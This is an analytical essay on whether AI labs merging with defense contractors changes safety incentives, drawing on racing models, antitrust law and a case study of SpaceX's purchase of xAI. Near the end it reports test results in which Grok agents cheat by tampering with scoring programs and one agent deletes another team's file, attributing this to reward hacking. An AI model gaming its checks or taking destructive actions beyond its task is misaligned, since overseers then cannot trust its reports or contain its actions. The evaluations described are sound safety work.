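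If a prime bought a lab, the number of teams (n) would stay the same, but enmity (e), which measures how much a team loses if a rival wins, might rise. A lab that hoped to supply the guidance software for a generation of missiles would have more to lose by coming second. With three teams, equal weight on capability and safety (μ = 1) and no information about capabilities, raising e from 0.5 to 1 doubles the chance of disaster from 33 to 67 percent. The model does not include military contracts, so applying it to this kind of merger is an inference from its formula.

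A military prize would widen the gap between winning and losing, which should make firms less safe. Some support for this comes from work on narrowing the gap. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a promise by every firm to give away part of the prize if it wins. If the firms pledge half of the prize to causes that a losing firm regards as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective value of e falls from 1 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster with three teams falls from 67 to 47 percent.

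### What a lab demands for a month's delay

Gan puts a number on the pressure, in a model where a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. The number is the smallest cut in risk for which a lab will accept another month's delay. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the dangerous period of development. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a probability of about 11 percent. A lab accepts the delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least

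Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving money a month later. The term κ describes how strongly speed wins the prize of commercial leadership, and π is that prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

The formula follows from what one lab gains by arriving a month early. It gets its money sooner, which is worth r, and it improves its odds against each rival by a factor of e^κ (e ≈ 2.718). Among N equal labs, the better odds raise its chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by Nπ, the value of the prize relative to the lab's whole expected stake, gives κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab's own speed adds only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the hurdle is N times the total gain.

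Gan uses r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5. With these values, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time, instead of one time in three. The hurdle, meaning the cut in risk that each lab demands, is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent with three labs and 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.25 percent with two. A merger that left two labs instead of three would therefore roughly halve it. Gan's own figure for two labs is slightly higher, at 5 percent, because the same prize makes up a larger share of the total when fewer labs have businesses of their own.

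The pressure to race is very strong at these values. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a lab racing two others would accept a month's delay only if it lowered that chance to just under 73 percent. Under a rule that bound all the labs equally, the same delay would be worthwhile for a 0.25 percent cut in cumulative hazard, which would barely change the probability. Three racing labs put half their computing power into research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. With two racing labs instead of three, the share of computing power put into research falls to 11 percent, the dangerous period lasts about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent.

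A real merger would probably achieve less than this. Gan keeps each lab's computing power fixed, so going from three labs to two is like one lab closing. Two labs that merged would pool their chips and might move faster than either did before. Gan also assumes at first that the industry's total hazard stays the same however many labs share it. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the hurdle for two labs is 7.5 percent, not much below the 8.25 percent for three. Total risk still falls in Gan's calculations, because there are fewer dangerous projects.

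### Adding a military prize

A vertical merger would leave the number of labs, N, at 3 but could raise π, the prize's share of the total. If military contracts raised π from 0.5 to 0.75, the hurdle would be 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.75 = 12 percent. Gan finds that labs facing such a prize put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and that the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. But Gan models a commercial prize, so applying the result to military contracts is an inference.

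It is also an extreme case, because π reaches 0.75 only if the whole prize triples, and for that the military prize must be worth twice as much as commercial leadership of the AI industry. If military work instead added 5 percent to the prize, in line with Dubach's estimate of the government's share of OpenAI's revenue, the hurdle would rise only from 8.25 to about 8.4 percent. All three labs would also have to compete for the contracts.

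A merger could have the opposite effect if it took the military business out of the contest. Suppose the prime promised to use its own lab's model whether or not a rival finished first. The lab would then have a large assured income that a catastrophe would destroy but a month's delay would not threaten. If that doubled the part of its business that doesn't depend on winning, its own hurdle would fall from 8.25 to 5.75 percent, with its rivals' speed unchanged. A guaranteed customer would therefore make the lab more patient, but as noted earlier, a prime that doesn't compare models has less reason to choose a well-tested one.

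All of these figures depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ at whatever value makes three labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. The strength of the contest is therefore an output of the assumed speed of the race. Gan also reports a 25 percent case:

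| Market | Hurdle if full-speed catastrophe risk is 75% | Hurdle if it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs, prize share 0.5 | 8.25% a month | about 1.7% |
| Two labs, prize share 0.5 | 4.25% | about 1.0% |
| Three labs, prize share 0.75 | 12.0% | about 2.2% |

The changes go in the same direction in both columns but are much smaller at 25 percent. In that case, removing only the contest closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent in the 75 percent case. The rest of the gap exists because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. If full-speed development carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

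One careful lab would also have a limited effect in Gan's model. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut capabilities research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three slowed. So even if a prime's money and caution made its own lab patient, most of the danger would remain with the others. If every lab did more safety research, they would race faster, which would cancel some of the benefit. Raising each lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power cuts the risk from 75 to 54 percent, but capabilities research rises to the limit the model allows.

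### Rivals in the testing condition

In the base case of the testing condition, a month's delay costs the firm $1 million and the test is just worth running. Suppose a rival is about to release a competing model, so that W rises from 1 to 4. The left side is still 12, but the right side is now 10 + 4 = 14, so the firm skips the test. If the firm bought that rival and W fell back to 1, it would run the test.

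The purchase could also lower R, because dissatisfied customers would have fewer places to go. If R fell from 7 to 5, the left side would be 10 and the right side 11, so the firm would still skip the test. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, describe the same conflict. A concentrated industry may take more account of the risks it creates, because its firms feel less pressure to release products quickly. But it also has less reason to satisfy its users, so they suggest regulating the leading labs somewhat like public utilities. They expect the market to concentrate anyway, because a frontier model costs a great deal to train and little to run. They warn in particular about labs extending their power into the industries that use their models.

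### What extra money does to a race

A prime could also give its lab more money, and the effect on safety would depend on how many rivals the lab has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose on average. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

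In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it reduces the risk of disaster only when the number of firms is below the critical number. Above that number, it increases the risk. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A prime's money would therefore reduce the risk if the market were already small enough and otherwise increase it, and the model doesn't establish whether a market with four main American labs is small enough.

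In that model every firm gets the extra money, whereas a prime would fund only its own lab. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) simulates a race in which one competitor can buy computing power more cheaply than the rest. If the discount is large enough, the others can barely compete, and the favored lab can be very safe. A small discount can make the outcome more dangerous, because the lab uses much of its advantage to go faster.

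That happens when safety becomes much harder to achieve as systems become more capable. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a lab spends on them. Suppose also that the odds of avoiding a disaster rise in proportion to safety, and that each doubling of performance cuts them to a quarter. If a lab doubled its spending on both, those odds would fall by 29 percent. Jensen and colleagues didn't study military money, but the Pentagon's agreements so far are so small beside the labs' computing bills that they would count as minor discounts on computing power.

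### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, whereas real labs can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

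The firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high enough, both can keep to the pace of safety research without government enforcement, because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will race. When the risk doesn't depend on the size of the leader's lead, the firms can sustain this restraint only if the risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoff is 0.5, so a risk of 0.7 is enough.

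Suppose a merger with a weapons maker raised α to 2.5 for one of the firms, because each improvement in its AI would also help sell weapons. Its cutoff would rise to 0.75, and it would prefer the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that lasting joint restraint requires both firms to prefer it, so this merger could end an arrangement that the other lab still wanted. This is also an inference, because neither firm in their model has a military owner.

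Secrecy makes restraint harder still. In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its AI model. If safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms hold back only if the delay is shorter than some limit. Developing models on a classified network would lengthen the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside the labs, such as the research group METR, as one way to shorten it.

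Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's result. Armstrong's teams each choose their level of safety once, so they can respond to what they learn only by cutting corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch cheating. Labs release AI models every few months and study each other's closely, which is much more like Fudenberg and Koh's setup, so I would give their result more weight here.

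### When the customer keeps part of the gain

In theory, a vertical merger has one clear advantage, which is that the lab keeps more of the benefit of making its model safer. A separate lab's safety work also helps the companies that build products on its model, but they pay for only part of that benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI supplier that sells access to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, and both the supplier and the firms can reduce them by paying for more safety training. A firm's training helps only that firm, while the supplier's helps all of them.

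The supplier negotiates its fees after it has done the safety work, so it receives only a fraction of the gain. Suppose it charges subscriptions and can bargain for half of the gain. If twice as much training data from the supplier is worth only about 1.4 times as much to a customer, and customers also do some safety work of their own, the supplier does a quarter of the work that would maximize the industry's total profit. The customers would gain as a group by paying for more, but each negotiates separately.

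If a prime that was one of those customers bought the lab, the combined company would keep the whole gain on the prime's own products. If the prime accounted for 5 percent of the lab's business, the company's share of the total gain would rise from 50 to 52.5 percent, and its safety work would rise by about 10 percent. These estimates extend Tsoy's formula to a merger that the paper doesn't analyze. The benefit would be modest unless the lab had a much larger military business.

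Tsoy's supplier model covers everyday errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also counts only the accidents that cost the supplier's customers money, so it excludes harm to outsiders, such as people under surveillance. Competition among the supplier's customers pushes each to spend more on safety than would suit the industry as a whole, but it also cuts into the profits that fund this spending.

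### What competition has done to quality elsewhere

Nobody has measured how the number of AI labs affects how careful they are. Economists have measured the effect of competition on quality in other industries, and the results depend on whether customers want the quality and can see it.

Car owners usually want their vehicles to pass emissions tests regardless of how much they pollute. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

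Companies that issue bonds also pay for the ratings on them, and they prefer high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated that business until a third agency, Fitch, grew from about a tenth of corporate bond ratings to about a third in the decade to 2007. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no such inflation once they controlled for lasting differences between industries, so this evidence is weaker than the garage study's.

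Competition among English hospitals has made care worse under some rules and better under others. In the 1990s, hospitals competed on price as well as quality, and the public couldn't compare their death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, but raised deaths after heart attacks. From 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital, fixed the prices and published more about quality. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper estimated in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that, under these rules, a 10 percent fall in market concentration cut deaths after heart attacks by about 3 percent.

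AI labs face both kinds of customer. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions wants fewer errors and can switch to a rival lab if it doesn't get them, so competition should raise R. A customer who wants a model that seldom refuses is like the car owner with a faulty exhaust. Because the Pentagon had other suppliers, it could tell Anthropic that they would accept its terms. Having fewer independent labs would therefore make it easier for a lab to refuse such terms, but a lab inside a prime would have an owner who wanted the contract. On testing, evidence from English hospitals suggests that competition helps when buyers can compare results, and Hausman's nuclear study suggests that it helps when a regulator can close unsafe plants.

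### How labs have responded to rivals

Labs address competition with rivals in their own safety policies. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to human-level AI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Keeping that promise would remove one competitor at the point when, in most of these models, having fewer competitors would help most.

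Later policies moved in the other direction. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, on condition that it announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally when its safeguards fell behind, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went on. Each change ties a lab's caution to what the least careful serious competitor does. Unlike buying that competitor, merging with a defense prime would not remove this reason to relax safeguards.

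The labs' leaders have also said they would prefer a slower race. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Their statements fit the models, in which each firm would accept a slower pace if the others kept to it. Critics have pointed out that the same statements would also suit established companies that wanted rules to keep out newcomers.

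Labs sometimes hold back a model despite competitive pressure. Reuters reported in the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI was independent and had strong rivals, so on the simplest account of racing it should have released the model. But a model that deceives its users would also have lost customers, so R and qL may have been large enough to outweigh the delay. OpenAI released a successor in November, which suggests that it lost weeks of sales but kept its place in the market.

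### Whether the law would accept a safety argument

American antitrust law is hostile to the argument that two labs should be allowed to merge because less competition would make AI safer. The leading case is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the people who used their buildings and bridges.

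In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, makes nearly the same argument about AI. The Supreme Court called the engineers' argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better and safer goods as well as cheaper ones, and that a profession seeking an exception must ask Congress for it.

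Mergers fall under a different statute, the Clayton Act, but courts have treated similar claims in much the same way. In 2014 a federal judge ordered St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital system, to give up a group of doctors it had bought, while accepting that the purchase might improve patients' care. An appeals court upheld the order in 2015, holding that better care was not enough because St. Luke's had to show that the merger would not reduce competition. Two labs could try to argue that their merger would produce a safer model that customers preferred, since quality is part of competition. But they would have to show that they could not build such a model separately, and they could not rely on arguing that rivalry itself is the danger.

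Enforcement agencies have more freedom than courts, because they can decide not to sue. The Federal Trade Commission did this for United Launch Alliance after the Pentagon argued that one company would launch rockets more reliably. If the Pentagon wanted two labs to merge, a similar argument might work again, even if a judge would have rejected it.

The law on agreements applies more directly to independent labs that want to slow down together. A joint promise to delay a release looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead lists other forms of cooperation, including testing each other's models and sharing accident reports, and warns that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage them. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government to explain what the law allows. Until that year, the two antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognized some benefits of cooperation among competitors.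 Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research ventures against their harms. Gan adds that the regular meetings the White House Accord provides for may still raise antitrust concerns.

Competing labs cannot be sure the law lets them agree to slow down, but a single company can delay its own model without asking anyone. This gives labs a reason to merge with each other that has little to do with products or prices. A merger between a lab and a defense prime would not have this benefit. It would be easier to get past a court, because the two companies sell different things, but the lab would face the same rivals and would find it no easier to agree lawfully with them on a slower pace.

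## SpaceX and xAI, a merger that has happened

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, in the only merger so far between a frontier lab and a military contractor. The merger did not remove any of xAI's competitors. Ten months have passed since the deal, enough for a rough comparison of xAI's safety record before and after it.

### The terms and the money

SpaceX valued itself at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent owners bargained over the price.

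xAI needed a richer owner. It was spending about $1 billion a month, and as Bloomberg Law noted, much of the little it earned came from Musk's other businesses. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies, 78 percent used OpenAI and 44 percent used Anthropic, but xAI did not register. Companies like these are probably the likeliest to pay extra for visible safety, so R, the premium for it in the testing condition, may have been low at xAI before a defense contractor owned it.

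SpaceX has billions of dollars in federal contracts, including with NASA and the Pentagon, while xAI's own Pentagon contract is capped at $200 million, according to Quartz. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the company's AI business lost $6.4 billion, according to Tunguz, an investor who analyzed the company's filing. The whole group lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion (Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026)). These totals include xAI for all of 2025 because SpaceX restated its accounts to combine companies that Musk already controlled.

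SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June. They peaked at $211 within days, then lost about half their value by early August, when Fortune (2026) reported that investors were anxious about the company's spending. AI accounted for $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion that SpaceX invested in the second quarter. Musk has enough votes to elect a majority of the board, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but cannot force the company to change its plans.

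The AI business also earns money from a competing lab, apparently Anthropic, which provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins, because SpaceX profits when Anthropic needs more computing power. An independent xAI with the same data centers could have earned this income too.

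### Grok in the armed forces

xAI's military business began before the merger. In December 2025, five months after awarding xAI its contract, the Pentagon agreed to add Grok to GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. In January 2026 Hegseth said that Grok would go live there "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It took about eight months longer. By then the product had a new name, and the Department of War announced it as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for its military satellite business. The Pentagon has approved this version for sensitive information that is not classified.

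Less is public about Grok's classified work, apart from the sworn statement in the gas turbine case that the Maven targeting program was using Grok.

The merger removed no known limit on military use, and xAI was already among the suppliers Hegseth contrasted with Anthropic in February. Before the merger, xAI was developing models for more sensitive government work, according to eWeek's *US Department of War Expands GenAI.mil Platform With xAI*. SpaceX therefore inherited the risks of separate military models from xAI, though SpaceX's money and military contacts may make those risks grow faster.

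### xAI's safety record on each side of the deal

xAI had a published safety framework both before and after the merger. It issued xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, and a revised version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), on 30 June. The earlier framework's list of standards includes the practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and the later list does not. This is a small change. Since the law now requires large developers to publish a framework, the fact that xAI still has one says little about its new owner.

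The company's reports on individual models changed more. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the release. By November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covered resistance to abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous abilities.

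After the merger, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered similar topics in April, with tests related to weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation. The emphasis then shifted in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, where the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, wrote that the card's main purpose was to describe the model's capabilities and show where it would be most useful. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a similar stated purpose but also documents safety in areas including biology, hacking, mental health and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

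Later readers therefore got safety results inside something closer to a product guide. Ownership by a defense contractor is unlikely to explain this, because a guide to a model's uses is written for software buyers. Also, xAI's worst documentation failure, the missing Grok 4 model card, came seven months before the merger.

Two outside assessments from before the merger were also unfavorable. In *Grok 4*, a page for its cloud customers, Microsoft rated the model as less aligned than the others it had evaluated and offered on its cloud service, with a higher likelihood of producing harmful content and worse results on safety tests. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI no credit for disclosing which of its own products had supplied training data.

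The evidence on safety staff is much thinner. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers. But a former engineer, Devin Kim, filed a lawsuit on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's listing. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim alleges that xAI fired him for pushing for safeguards on Grok, shortly before he was due to speak to its leaders about AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

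The firing took place in September 2025, about five months before the merger, so SpaceX's ownership didn't cause the firing, even if Kim proves every claim. Kim also alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected it. If so, a new parent company would have helped only if it had checked what the lab's managers were doing.

### The lawsuits over Grok's images

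The most serious public incident also began before the merger. xAI let all users generate and edit images with Grok in December 2025, and by January people were using it to make realistic sexual images of others without their consent. Researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Quartz counted 35 state attorneys general who had urged the company to do more.

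Most of the government lawsuits came after the merger. Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was behind its rivals (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). The state also alleges that when xAI limited the image tool to paying users in January, it simply made the abuse profitable.

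New Mexico followed with a lawsuit on 1 December, alleging that Grok produced dozens of sexual images of adults and children in the state and that xAI's managers ignored warnings from employees, testers and users. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists SpaceX and Musk among the defendants. The state's announcement does not give dates for the warnings (Bot Mutiny, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*, 2026), so it is unclear whether managers received any of them after SpaceX took over.

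No court has ruled on these allegations. The AI unit, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded to the Virginia and Oregon suits by saying that such material was "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. It blames the users, and in July it sued one it accused of making child abuse images with Grok.

If Virginia is right about the motive, R was negative for this kind of caution. Some customers wanted a model that refused less, and xAI advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems rejected. The Pentagon also prefers fewer refusals, but xAI already had that incentive from its consumer business.

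The merger did change L, the loss the firm would bear. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is about two weeks of xAI's spending at the time of the merger and less than 3 percent of the combined company's 2025 revenue. SpaceX could also pay a larger judgment than xAI could have alone, and because states have sued SpaceX directly, they may not need to hold it liable for xAI's debts as its parent. But individual penalties are small. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each willful violation, so even 1,000 violations would cost $5 million, though the state also wants the companies to give up their profits.

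Disclosure to investors improved. In its listing documents, SpaceX acknowledged that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode brought "heightened risks", including exploitative images, and that regulators were investigating. xAI had no duty to publish such a warning while it was private. But an independent xAI would have had to disclose similar risks if it had listed its own shares. SpaceX could also keep selling the product after disclosing the risk.

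### Grok 4.7 and the cheating tests

On 21 September 2026, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* announced the company's largest safety changes since the merger. The company said it had built "an entirely new safeguard stack" (layers of protection against misuse) and that no model it had tested was better at refusing dangerous requests or resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. Grok 4.7 let through 3.3 percent of the risky hacking requests in HackerBench, the company's own test.

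Outside testers soon found a different weakness. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in early December, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios, with five attempts at each variant. In one, an agent that had been asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The published results include:

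| Model | Maker | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. The gap between Grok 4.7 and the best models is still far too large to be luck, but its gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash may be luck. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

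These results don't contradict SpaceX's claims, because the company described how Grok 4.7 handles dangerous requests and Gray Swan tested whether it cheats on harmless ones. The cheating may come from Grok 4.7's longer period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can teach it to fool the scorer. However, SpaceX's competitors also use reinforcement learning, and some of their models rarely cheat.

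Google's results are the best reason not to blame defense ownership. Google has not merged with a prime, yet one of its models cheated more often than Grok 4.7 and another cheated in only 8 percent of runs. These two models differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra do.

### What a fair comparison would need

The merger left Musk in control, so it didn't bring in a new owner with different priorities, as Lockheed Martin buying OpenAI would. California's disclosure law took effect a month before the merger, SpaceX listed its shares four months after it, and xAI began training larger models. Any of these could have changed xAI's safety work in 2026.

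Comparing xAI with labs that did not merge would control for changes that affected the whole industry, as Hausman did with nuclear reactors. Suppose, with invented figures, that Gray Swan tested older models in the same scenarios and found that Grok 4.1 cheated in 40 percent of runs and other labs' models of the same age in 25 percent. If the other labs' current models averaged 10 percent, their rate would have fallen by 15 points while Grok's rose by about 11, so the estimated effect of the merger would be an increase of about 26 points. That estimate would depend heavily on the choice of models. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Gemini 4 Neon to represent Google could change it completely.

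Even with perfect tests, the small number of labs would be a statistical problem. Researchers could repeat the calculation for each of the four main American labs, as if each had merged, and see whether xAI stood out. But if the merger had no effect and the labs were otherwise alike, xAI would still have the worst result one time in four. To reach the usual 5 percent standard this way, researchers would need at least 20 labs, or several more mergers.

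Two lawsuits should provide narrower evidence sooner. Kim's could reveal internal records about who decided on safety testing at xAI, and New Mexico's could show when the warnings it describes were given. If managers ignored similar warnings both before and after February, SpaceX's ownership probably made little difference to how they responded.

The outside audit under the White House Accord should also provide a test, if the auditor examines both Starshield's version of Grok and the public one and can tell whether military customers get weaker safeguards. SpaceX has told investors it intends to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules, which it can do because Musk controls the votes. The independence of the board committee that reviews the audit will therefore depend largely on whom Musk allows onto it.
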